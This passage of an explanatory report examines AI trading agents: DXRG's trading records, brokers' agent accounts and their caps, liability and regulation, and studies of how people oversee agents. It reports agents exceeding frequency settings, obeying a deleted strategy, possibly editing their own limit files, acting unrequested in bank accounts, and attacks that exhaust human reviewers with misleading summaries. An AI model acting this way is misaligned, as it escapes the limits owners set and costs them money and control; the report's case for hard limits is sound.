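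In this record, the effect of a shared model can't be separated from that of a shared prompt or shared market data. DXRG's separate test of token names suggests that using several models would not remove every common bias. In 18,560 model calls, DXRG rotated the names attached to the same market data. The models made more purchases of tokens with animal names, even when their explanations cited only the data, and the pattern was similar across Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. Wang and Saxena cite another study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

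Most users of DX Terminal Pro lost money. The median vault ended with about 49 per cent of its starting value, and only 16.2 per cent finished in profit. Yet users withdrew ether equal to 92 per cent of total deposits. This could happen if the larger vaults lost a smaller share or their owners withdrew ether that the agents had never traded. The agents mostly traded against one another and paid a fee each time, so most of them would probably have lost money even with a much better model.

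Owners who specified exit conditions or changes to particular settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked their agents to outperform. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy forms but never the chat, 41 per cent made a profit. DXRG did not assign owners to these groups at random, and people who write precise exit rules may also know more about trading. Precise instructions are easier to check, which is a good reason to use them even if they do not raise profits.

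### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

DXAP agents traded perpetual futures on about 100 assets on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most traded with a pretend $10,000 at live prices. Between 500 and 599 agents took part over the life of the system, though only about 100 were active at once. Nearly all the active agents used one model, Qwen3.7-Plus.

Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the asset's price had been during the previous day. The typical hourly move in the table is the standard deviation of hourly returns.

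| Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5 per cent in the calmest group of markets and 8.6 per cent in the wildest. At 5 times leverage, the owner would gain or lose about 7.5 per cent of the money behind the position in the calmest group and 43 per cent in the wildest. To keep risk equal, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 times in the calmest group to about 0.9 times in the wildest. Instead, positions in the wilder markets were usually larger.

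Only 205 positions were closed by liquidation, but they accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses. Of these, 128 (62 per cent) belonged to agents that combined a momentum strategy, which follows recent price moves, with the highest trading frequency setting. These agents held about 11 per cent of all positions, and roughly 18 per cent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 per cent of the rest. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated.

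An operator could use this pattern to decide which accounts need tighter limits, but it does not prove that a lower frequency setting would have prevented the losses, because users who chose the maximum frequency may also have asked for more leverage. On DXAP's simulated exchange, the price could fall by about 19.7 per cent before a purchase with 5 times leverage was liquidated, so many liquidated positions probably had more leverage than the median.

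DXRG also tried requiring the model to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and state that distance before opening a position. Agents did so in 45 per cent of cases, but it did not change the position sizes they chose. Liquidation ended 5.8 per cent of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2 per cent of the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents stated the distance when they already intended an aggressive trade. The agents that complied may have differed from those that did not, so the comparison doesn't show that the calculation made trades riskier. Still, the results show that a correct warning in an agent's own reasoning cannot replace a hard limit on leverage.

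### What a bracket can repair

The most useful change that DXRG measured was a fixed bracket, which would close a position after the price moved 2 per cent against it or 4 per cent in its favour. Compared with the agents' actual exits, the bracket improved the result by an average of 39 basis points per position (95 per cent interval about 21 to 57), or $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

About 60 per cent of the improvement came from preventing liquidations. If an agent puts $1,000 of the owner's money behind a $5,000 position, a stop at 2 per cent loses $100, while liquidation loses nearly all of the $1,000. Without the liquidated positions, the average improvement was 16.6 basis points. The bracket mainly removed a few very large losses and did not make the agents better at choosing what to buy.

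It also did not make them profitable. A price that moves at random reaches a gain of 4 per cent before a loss of 2 per cent about one time in three, so a 2%/4% bracket breaks even before costs. DXAP's standard fee of 5.5 basis points each way turns that into an average loss of 11 basis points. The best of the 16 exit rules that DXRG tried lost 9.5 basis points per position, roughly what an agent with no forecasting ability would lose. Wider stops lowered returns by about 69 basis points in the most volatile quarter, which suggests that an agent should respond to volatility by taking a smaller position.

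Barton and colleagues also argue that agents waste good opportunities, but their figures do not show this. In 43 per cent of positions, the price moved at least 3 per cent in the agent's favour within 24 hours, and about half of those positions still closed at a loss. A price moving at random with the volatilities in the table would reach that level about 42 per cent of the time, and it would often fall back afterwards.

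A bracket works only if the exchange has received it. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions opened without their protective orders because DXAP had reached a quota and its software did not retry. DXRG recommends a single operation that either opens the position with its protective orders or does neither. Until a platform offers that, the agent's software should check with the exchange that the stop exists and close the position if it is missing.

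Another operator's record shows that a stop can add little once losses are already under control. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026), staff at Hygentra, which develops trading agents for retail investors, examined 2,627 positions from four agents, 18 per cent of them real orders. Declared stops contained 97.5 per cent of losses by value. If every stop had worked perfectly, the worst agent's average result would have improved only from −0.043 to −0.023 per cent per trade.

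Naja and colleagues treat the agents' unchanging stops as a sign of discipline, while Barton and colleagues treat unchanging leverage as a defect. An agent can follow a rule perfectly even if the rule doesn't depend on market conditions. Hygentra's trades lost money on average when bitcoin was calm and made money when it was volatile, the reverse of DXAP's pattern. The two teams measured volatility differently, and Hygentra's record includes only 34 highly volatile days, so neither pattern is a safe basis for deciding when an agent should trade.

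Hygentra's controls also failed at times. One agent exceeded its limit of five open positions for 28 days, holding as many as seven. A configuration change disabled stops and profit targets for all four agents from 13 to 25 August, a period that included a sharp rally. As with DXAP's missing brackets, the fault was in the software around the model.

### When a slider and a sentence disagree

Barton and colleagues report opposite results in DX Terminal Pro and DXAP when users' slider settings conflicted with their written strategies. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders limited the effect of the text. At the lowest activity setting, agents with an insistent written strategy traded in 3.95 per cent of turns, compared with 1.51 per cent for other agents at that setting and 16.8 per cent for agents at the highest setting. In DXAP, the text often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far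 more often than the setting indicated.

The sliders in DX Terminal Pro were soft instructions, because the software put their values into the prompt. In both systems, the outcome depended partly on how DXRG presented two competing requests to the model. An owner who reads "trading frequency: 1" as a limit needs software that counts orders and blocks any above it.

DXAP also gives a reason to doubt that settings generally matter more than text, because a precise written instruction can work much like a setting. Each step on the risk slider added only 0.425 to an agent's leverage, but when users named a level of leverage in their written strategies, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

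An agent may keep following an instruction after its owner deletes it. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and still cited the strategy three weeks later. When an owner withdraws an instruction, the software also needs to remove it from the agent's saved notes.

In the clearest causal result from DXAP, agents were more likely to choose assets that the prompt listed. The prompt showed the three assets with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three most heavily traded. Agents chose the third-largest gainer 290 times and the fourth-largest, which was not listed as a top gainer, 160 times. After adjusting for the general trend across ranks, Barton and colleagues estimate that displaying an asset made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose it. The third and fourth assets had similar market conditions, so the display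 is the likely cause. When agents chose recent winners, the average return over the next four hours was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effect of the operating layer may vary between models. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, with five designs for the surrounding software. Qwen3.8 Flash Next handled 82.1 per cent of cases correctly when it had to search for the rules, and 93.6 per cent when the design included a reviewer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed. The evidence that the effect differs between models was only suggestive.

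### Replaying the same decisions with other models

In June 2026, DXRG gave 416 recorded trading situations to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. DXRG scored each decision by how much less it earned than the best available choice in hindsight. The models' average shortfalls ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This result does not show that the models trade equally well. Most of the shortfall probably came from price moves that nobody could have predicted, which can hide a small difference in skill. An advantage of 5 basis points on a $5,000 position is worth $2.50, or $1,000 over 400 trades. A test of 416 situations from seven days could easily miss an advantage that small. The comparison also covered only two families of models, and a replay cannot show how a model's earlier trades would have changed its later choices.

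The models did differ in consistency. When DXRG removed the option of doing nothing and repeated each of 280 situations three times, Claude changed its chosen asset or direction in 35 per cent of them, and the Qwen models in about 90 to 95 per cent. The changes had no measurable effect on results, but they would make it harder for an owner to predict or reproduce a trade. Running the 416 situations cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus. For an owner with $10,000, that difference may matter more than any forecasting improvement this test could have missed.

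*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reaches a similar result on American shares, using separate data. Half of the 9,101 purchases and sales it examines beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500 over the next five trading days. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better.

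DXRG found the same problem in its own tests. Agents with identical prompts produced results that differed by about $3,500, and starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. An owner comparing two prompts should therefore run several copies of each.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of model matters. In the live trial by Fan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash waited for clear news before acting and held its cryptocurrency through a fall. It lost 18.6 per cent, while DeepSeek lost 12.2 per cent with the same surrounding software. Because the results cover only two weeks, chance could also explain the difference.

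### How poor were the results, and who can check them?

DXAP's agents lost $217,000, most of it pretend money, between 8 June and 26 July. That figure includes fees, which Barton and colleagues restated at a single rate. Without fees, the agents would still have lost $148,000. In the week to 15 August, 15 per cent of active agents made a profit, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of ordinary traders on Hyperliquid. The comparison covers only one week, and DXRG drew the sample from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

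Real trading would probably have gone worse. DXAP's simulation left out slippage and funding, a regular payment between the two sides of a perpetual futures contract. It also liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would. Barton and colleagues analysed a small set of real trades together with the simulated ones, so the combined results do not show how much these simplifications matter.

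DXRG builds the surrounding software, so it has an interest in the conclusion that this software matters most. But it has also published results that make its agents look bad and withdrawn three earlier findings. One came from a timestamp error, and the other two did not hold up when the team checked which dates they came from. Outsiders can inspect DX Terminal Pro's trades on a public blockchain. DXAP is harder to check because its raw records contain users' identities, and DXRG publishes only summaries.

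A public trading record may not show whether an agent made the decisions. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent cryptocurrency projects that said they used AI for investment. Only three actively traded pooled money. The blockchain recorded their transactions, but the researchers could not confirm whether software or a person had started them.

Yu, Zhao and Sui studied a partly overlapping group of 11 projects, comparing the results of the projects' own investments with those of people who had bought their tokens. At the latest count, the investments were $34.3 million in profit, while 925,323 token holders had together lost $191.7 million. Token holders did not reliably get a share of the trading profits, and token prices depended largely on demand from other buyers. DX Terminal Pro's users, by contrast, owned the contents of their vaults, so their results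 depended directly on what their agents bought and sold.

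## Brokers' agent accounts: permissions, incidents and liability

DXRG's users had to move their money into systems it had built for agents, but in 2026 several brokers began letting agents trade in ordinary customers' accounts. Public, an American broker, started on 31 March, according to Finder. Webull opened a connection in April that lets customers who can't program have an agent place, change and cancel orders, TMCnet (2026) reports. *Moomoo Joins the Agentic Investing Club, a Month Behind eToro* (Chmiel, 2026) dates the broker Moomoo's launch of agent trading to 23 April. Robinhood followed on 27 May and Coinbase on 11 June. On 23 June the finance company SoFi introduced Composer, a trading platform it had just bought.

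Customers of Robinhood, Coinbase, Webull and Moomoo can connect their own agent. The first three use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs such as Claude and ChatGPT work with other companies' services. Public and Composer supply the AI themselves.

The Information reports that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, so at most about 0.25 per cent of them had one. Many of these users were experimenting, for example by comparing an agent's results with their own, and some appeared to use the agent mainly for research.

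### How much the agent decides

Two of the sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* show how much an agent's discretion can vary within one account. In the first, the user tells the agent to buy $100 of a certain share every time the price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. In the second, the user asks for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", and the agent chooses the companies and how much to invest in each.

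Public's product is closer to the first kind. The customer describes a task, and the AI turns the description into confirmation screens. Once the customer confirms them, Public carries out the transactions whenever the conditions are met. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* includes the launch claim that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, however, warns that the AI's interpretations may contain errors and makes the customer responsible for finding them before activating the agent.

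Similarly, Composer's AI helps the customer write rules, which the platform then follows automatically. SoFi (2026) contrasts this with tools in which an AI continuously makes trading decisions. Customers can read the rules and test them on past prices, which is much harder to do with a language model's judgement. A mistake in a rule will still repeat until somebody notices it.

Composer's customers can also pick from over 2,000 strategies that other users have built, after seeing how each would have performed in the past. Even if none of those strategies had any merit, luck would give more than 40 of them a t-statistic above 2, so an impressive backtest from such a list is weak evidence that the strategy works.

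### Five products compared

The table compares the main controls. For Webull, it describes the May 2026 version of the software that connects an agent to an account.

| Product | Separate money for the agent | Approval before trades | Caps on size or loss | Notice and disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Yes, in a dedicated account | On by default in the later version | The deposit | A notification for each trade, and a button to disconnect |
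| Public | No, the agent uses the customer's existing account | Once, when the customer activates the agent | Whatever the customer's instructions specify | No warning before a trade, but the customer can pause or stop the agent |
| Coinbase | Optional, and only for ordinary cryptocurrency purchases | Depends on how the customer connects | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours | The customer revokes access in the account settings |
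| Composer | Not stated in SoFi's launch release | When the customer activates a strategy | Whatever the rules specify | The customer has to check the account |
| Webull | No, the agent uses the main account | Recommended | $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, unless the customer changes them | A log of orders, and a setting that removes the trading tools |

All five companies leave trading losses with the customer. Robinhood (2026) states that customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. Coinbase holds customers solely responsible for reviewing and authorising trades, and Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions, according to Finder. A 2025 version of Composer's *Terms of Service*, written before SoFi bought the company, rules out liability for trading losses.

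Public's agreement is the most detailed. If an agent departs from its instructions, the customer should report it and must act immediately to limit the loss. Public accepts no liability for damages arising from the AI's output. For most other claims, it limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. Under that clause, a customer who paid $100 in fees in that period and lost $5,000 could recover at most $100.

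### Spending caps and loss caps

None of the controls in the table stops an agent after it has lost a set amount. Robinhood's separate account comes closest, because an agent that buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than the deposit. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes an early version that could only buy shares and sell them again, so the deposit capped losses. Robinhood has since added options (contracts on the future price of an asset), and its *Put institutional power to work* warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

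Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day as the trading accounts. Cardholders can set a spending limit that the agent cannot change, and can require approval of every purchase. The launch statement describes no equivalent cap on the size of a share order, even though a bad trade can cost far more than a bad purchase.

Coinbase has the most developed spending caps. When it launched its product in June, it compared the arrangement to giving the agent a gift card, but it had not yet added caps on trade size and spending, which it said were coming "soon". By December, customers could set a maximum value for each order and for all orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers, so neither the agent nor the prompt can change them. If Coinbase cannot work out an order's value, it refuses the order, as Citigroup's system should have done when its price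 feed failed.

The spending caps are optional, and there is no default. They don't apply when the agent closes a position or uses a stop-loss attached to an order. This exception makes sense because a cap that blocked a stop-loss would keep the owner in a losing position. Even with a cap of $1,000 a day, an agent can buy $30,000 of a falling asset in a month.

Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio before connecting an agent, and to put in only what they can afford to lose. However, in its guide for agents, Coinbase tells them to explain separate portfolios only if the user asks about them. A separate portfolio would be most useful for American futures contracts, because they involve leverage, but these are available only in the customer's default portfolio.

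Webull's limits are easier to change. Its software runs on the customer's computer and reads the limits from a settings file or from the program that starts it. Webull warns that an AI assistant may be able to read a settings file kept in its workspace. An assistant that can also edit files there could presumably raise its own limits. Customers who only want advice can switch off the trading tools. The software starts in a practice environment unless the customer selects live trading.

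Suppose a customer has $50,000 with a broker, and a faulty agent tries to buy $5,000 of the same share ten times in a day. The share then falls 20 per cent. If the agent is limited to a separate account holding $2,000 and spends it all, the customer loses $400. If the agent can use the whole account with a 24-hour cap of $5,000, the customer loses $1,000, and the agent can buy more the next day. Webull's default cap permits all ten orders, as long as none is for more than 1,000 shares, and the customer loses $10,000.

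The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit also offers a leverage limit in its accounts for agents. This would address the problem in DXAP, where agents used 5 times leverage in both calm and volatile markets. It doesn't cap losses, because an agent with low leverage can still lose money slowly for months. An owner who wants trading to stop after a loss of $500 has to watch the account or write separate software to check the balance.

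### Approving trades and stopping the agent

A customer's approval of trades is a hard limit if the broker's software requires it, but only an instruction if the agent decides whether to ask. At launch, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", and customers could tell their agents to trade without asking. Its later product page lists trade approvals that are on by default.

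At Coinbase, the same order request to an AI agent could lead to a request for confirmation, a trade or a refusal, depending on the app, even if the customer's account settings stay the same. Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin, available in the United States, shows a Coinbase confirmation card before it places an order, but a customer who connects ChatGPT through a custom MCP server doesn't get one. In Coinbase's tests, Claude previewed orders and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed them in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version would place. Coinbase cannot provide previews or confirmation cards for some international futures, which are among its riskier products.

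A customer can easily end an agent's access to a Coinbase account by revoking its connection, but deleting a chat or the agent's saved instructions doesn't do this. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, switching off the agent does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. That agreement covers employees who tested an agent inside the app, not customers, but customers probably face the same risk. After disconnecting an agent, the customer still has to cancel open orders and decide what to do with whatever the agent bought.

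### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its money

Finder reports that an OpenAI employee built an agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026, gave it $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes". The agent controlled cryptocurrency directly, without a broker. On 22 February, within three days of going live, it tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X but transferred all its holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account.

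A cap on the value of each transfer, which is a common limit, would have stopped this. If the wallet's software had refused any payment above $100, it would have blocked the larger transfer but still allowed the tip. Finder attributes the mistake to a misread instruction, but the cap would have worked whatever the cause. The software had no way to check a soft instruction like "Make no mistakes".

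Finder argues that its own advice to investors, including separate accounts, spending limits and manual approval, would not have prevented the loss. The agent was not a customer of any of the five companies, and nobody had time to react. The argument about reaction time holds for notifications and activity feeds, which only help after the event. But a hard cap works without anyone reacting, and so does an approval screen if the person reads the amount. Separate funding limits how much money an agent can reach, but it would not have helped here because Lobstar Wilde gave away its own holdings.

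Coinbase's controls would have stopped such a transfer in a different way. Its tools for agents cannot send money out of the customer's account, except to pay approved data companies up to 5 USDC (about $5 in digital currency) at a time. An agent could still waste money through many small payments, but a single mistaken payment could not empty the account. The drawback is that these controls would also have blocked the tip Lobstar Wilde was trying to send.

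### Agents in customers' bank accounts

In late October 2026 the news site Axios reported that American banks had detected AI agents using customers' accounts. According to TheBlaze (2026), many of the agents appeared to have logged in with valid usernames and passwords that customers had given them. Other activity suggested that some agents had entered accounts without permission. Protos adds that bots had tried to start cash transfers, and that some agents seemed to take actions the customer had not requested, such as trying to contact banks' call centres.

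A customer who shares a password with an agent gives it nearly all of their own permissions. The bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, so it cannot easily let the agent read a balance while stopping it from sending money. The customer has to change the password to end the agent's access. An authorised connection, such as the ones brokers offer, identifies the agent and can give it only some of the customer's permissions.

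Most banks already prohibited customers from sharing their passwords. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, repeated the warning against this and pointed customers to open banking, which lets them authorise another company to receive their account data. Wells Fargo said it had taken steps to block unauthorised agents from customers' funds. Under the terms of both Wells Fargo and Citi, customers who let an agent use their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes.

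The technology investor David Sacks argued that most of this activity was customers delegating tasks and "in no way cyberattacks". He wanted banks to support agents that customers direct, and called read-only access a sensible first step, which several banks already supported or were moving towards. He considered permission to move money a different category of risk. A read-only agent can find an unusual fee or recommend moving cash to a savings account, but it can only give advice.

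Read-only access can expose a customer's information even when the agent's trading is limited. A Robinhood agent can trade in only one account, but it can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that this includes the account numbers. Once the information reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply, not Robinhood's.

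The news may have unsettled investors more than the evidence justified. Protos reports that five large banks lost a combined $22.8 billion in market value within hours, but shares in Morgan Stanley and Citi fell by less than 2 per cent, and bank shares often move that much for other reasons. The trade publication American Banker corrected a story that wrongly reported an AI breach at Morgan Stanley. None of these reports gives the number of agents the banks found or the amount customers lost, if any.

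### What investor insurance covers

If a US broker fails and customers' assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. SIPC can replace missing shares, but it doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice. It therefore wouldn't compensate a customer whose agent lost $6,000 of a $10,000 account on bad trades at a healthy broker.

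Webull has additional insurance through Lloyd's of London for customers with larger accounts, but it also excludes losses in market value. SIPC does not protect futures accounts at Webull or cryptocurrency held through Robinhood. A court is also unlikely to cancel a trade just because a program made it by mistake, as Quoine's failed defence suggests, so the owner usually has to bear the loss.

In a dispute, Robinhood's support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The comparison could help the customer show that the agent did not follow instructions, but Robinhood's terms exclude responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions. The customer would have to seek compensation from the AI company, whose own terms may also limit its liability.

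### Must the developer of an agent register?

In the United States, a broker is broadly someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and an investment adviser is someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. Both normally have to register. In their letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman ask when an agent or its developer would fall under these rules.

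A developer could arguably be treated as an adviser because customers pay for its model, which may recommend a particular share to a particular person. But a company that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a broker, and the customer chooses the strategy. The maker of a spreadsheet does not become an adviser when someone uses it to pick shares. This argument would be much weaker for a company that advertises its agent as a trader. A developer that took a fee for each trade would look more like a broker.

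Coinbase for Agents connects a customer's own agent to Coinbase, while Coinbase Advisor is a registered adviser inside the Coinbase app. According to Finder, Coinbase Advisor has a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put the client's interests first) and needs the user's approval before it acts. Its terms still make the customer responsible for trading. Registration would therefore give customers grounds to complain about careless or self-interested advice, but it would not insure them against losses.

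European law might classify the same products differently. If supervisors treated agents as ESMA treats copy trading, a company that supplied an agent could count as a portfolio manager and need authorisation, even if its terms described every decision as the customer's own.

### Can a broker disclaim supervision?

Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" connected agents. Foster and Sherman ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of a broker's duties. The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. A broker can therefore agree with a customer on who bears an ordinary trading loss, but the agreement cannot remove the broker's duty to check orders before they reach an exchange.

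It is less clear how far a broker must examine the agent behind those orders. Another rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or strategy. If a customer connects an agent that the broker neither chose nor recommended, the broker can reasonably argue that it made no recommendation.

That argument becomes harder to make as brokers supply more of the agent. Robinhood now offers agents inside its own app, with a choice of models and ready-made tools for scanning the market and reviewing a portfolio. Another company still supplies the language model, but Robinhood provides much of the operating layer. In DXRG's systems, that layer strongly affected how agents behaved. If a ready-made tool repeatedly steered customers towards the same shares, a regulator might well treat the result as the broker's recommendation.

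### Questions from Congress and regulators

Seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee signed the letter of 23 June 2026. It contains 13 questions, with answers due by 31 July. Several concern whether the SEC discussed these products with brokers or formally approved them before launch. Others concern whether AI companies may use customers' financial data, and whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on rumours or manipulated information. By late August nobody had reported a public reply from the SEC, according to Finder.

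The letter also asks whether the SEC has required or recommended particular safeguards. Its examples include approval procedures, transaction logs, and limits on funding, positions and order size, but not a limit on losses.

The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, held a forum on 28 October 2026 that discussed "know your agent". The phrase adapts "know your customer", the rule that financial firms must verify who their customers are. For an agent, a firm might need to know who owns it, which model it uses and what it has authority to do. Such checks would have helped the banks distinguish an agent from its owner, but they would not show whether the agent trades well. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks and asked the industry for suggestions. Neither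 the letter nor the forum created a rule, and the FINRA and SEC statements described earlier rely on existing law.

The House letter also raises the danger of herding, and the Bank of England has warned that similar models could act together and make market stress worse. Robinhood's agent accounts are probably too few to move the share prices of the largest companies, but small companies are more exposed. If 10,000 customers used the sample instruction about little-known AI suppliers, and the same model led each of them to put $500 into the same company, they would buy $5 million of its shares, which could exceed a normal day's trading in a very small company. A broker can see many customers' orders at once, so it could detect this pattern when no single customer could.

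### Wider access or more restraint?

Supporters of wider access want ordinary investors to have tools that large firms already use. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, told CNBC that eventually "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent". Semafor describes Robinhood's product as a way for retail customers to compete more closely with institutions. But institutions also have test environments, risk staff and independent checks on their agents' orders, while a retail customer gets only the agent and a phone notification.

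A better argument for official connections is that a ban doesn't necessarily keep agents out. Bank customers gave agents their passwords even though most banks prohibited it. Robinhood says its official connection replaces the workarounds people would otherwise need. An official connection can cap spending and block withdrawals, and the customer can revoke it separately from their own login.

The argument for restraint is that customers may be unable to judge or control the risk they are taking on. Robinhood itself warns that agents' strategies may move quickly and be hard to stop in real time. Semafor raises concerns about investors who already tend to panic when markets fall. In the trials and operating records so far, most agents showed little sign of the higher profits that might justify those risks.

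Brokers could address much of this concern without closing their agent accounts. They could start every new agent with read-only access and a separate account, and require the customer to set a spending cap and a loss limit before the agent's first trade. Coinbase already enforces spending caps on its servers, so enforcing a loss limit in a similar way looks feasible. Brokers would need clear rules for how to price open positions and what happens to them when trading stops. Customers could still raise the limits themselves, through a screen that the agent cannot access.

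## Studies of people who delegate or supervise trading

A broker's customer can approve an agent's trades one at a time, or set limits beforehand and let it trade. The closest evidence on which approach works better comes from studies of people who supervise agents doing other work, investors who used automated advice, and human traders who traded under limits.

### How many dangerous actions a reviewer catches

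The largest test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

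The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check stopped alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than an owner whose savings are at stake. However, Citigroup's trader did not read the warnings even though real money was at stake.

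In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless actions, and people may reject a plan because they want something else. Still, the difference suggests that people look more closely when they have something substantial to judge. The owner of a trading agent might do better to review its strategy and limits once a month than every order.

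Approving orders without reading them is a fairly natural response to rare errors. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous and each order takes 20 seconds to check. An owner would spend about 5.6 hours reviewing orders for each dangerous one. If the owner caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous orders, each one caught would take about 41 hours of checking.

### Why asking more often can catch less

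Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users approve one prompt after another to keep an agent working and stop paying close attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers more actions to a person can therefore be less safe than one that refers fewer.

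Suppose an agent places 100 orders in a day and five of them, spread evenly through the day, are dangerous. If the owner has to approve all 100 and catches 17 per cent of the dangerous orders in the first half and 5 per cent in the second, the owner catches an average of 0.55 dangerous orders. Now suppose the software asks only about the ten largest orders, which include four of the dangerous ones. The owner, still fresh, catches 17 per cent of those four, an average of 0.68. That is slightly better with a tenth as many approvals, but more than four dangerous orders still get through on average. A hard limit on order size would stop all four of the large dangerous orders.

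Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an alert reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. One prompt named a script that looked routine but could contain any code. The study covers only reported incidents, so it cannot show how often agents cause harm under each arrangement.

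*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the request itself. Each of the five $10,000 orders in the earlier example looked reasonable alone, but together they took the account to 5 times leverage. An approval screen should therefore show the order and the total position and leverage that would result from it.

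Attackers can also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent that writes its own approval requests could pass on such a summary without detecting the attack, so the figures the reviewer sees should come from the broker.

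People do improve agents' work in other ways. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. The people corrected errors and supplied preferences and knowledge the agents lacked. An owner can likewise tell a trading agent that they will need the money for a house next year, which no automated check could work out from share prices.

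### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users tend to approve fewer individual actions and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an observational study of usage records, and one of its analyses covers about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

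Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. That is plausible, but the study did not assign people to either method, and those who continue for 750 sessions may have differed from the start. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

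Interrupting an agent works better in programming than in trading, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a completed trade usually stands. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions taken through its API, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The share would be far higher for an agent that mainly places market orders.

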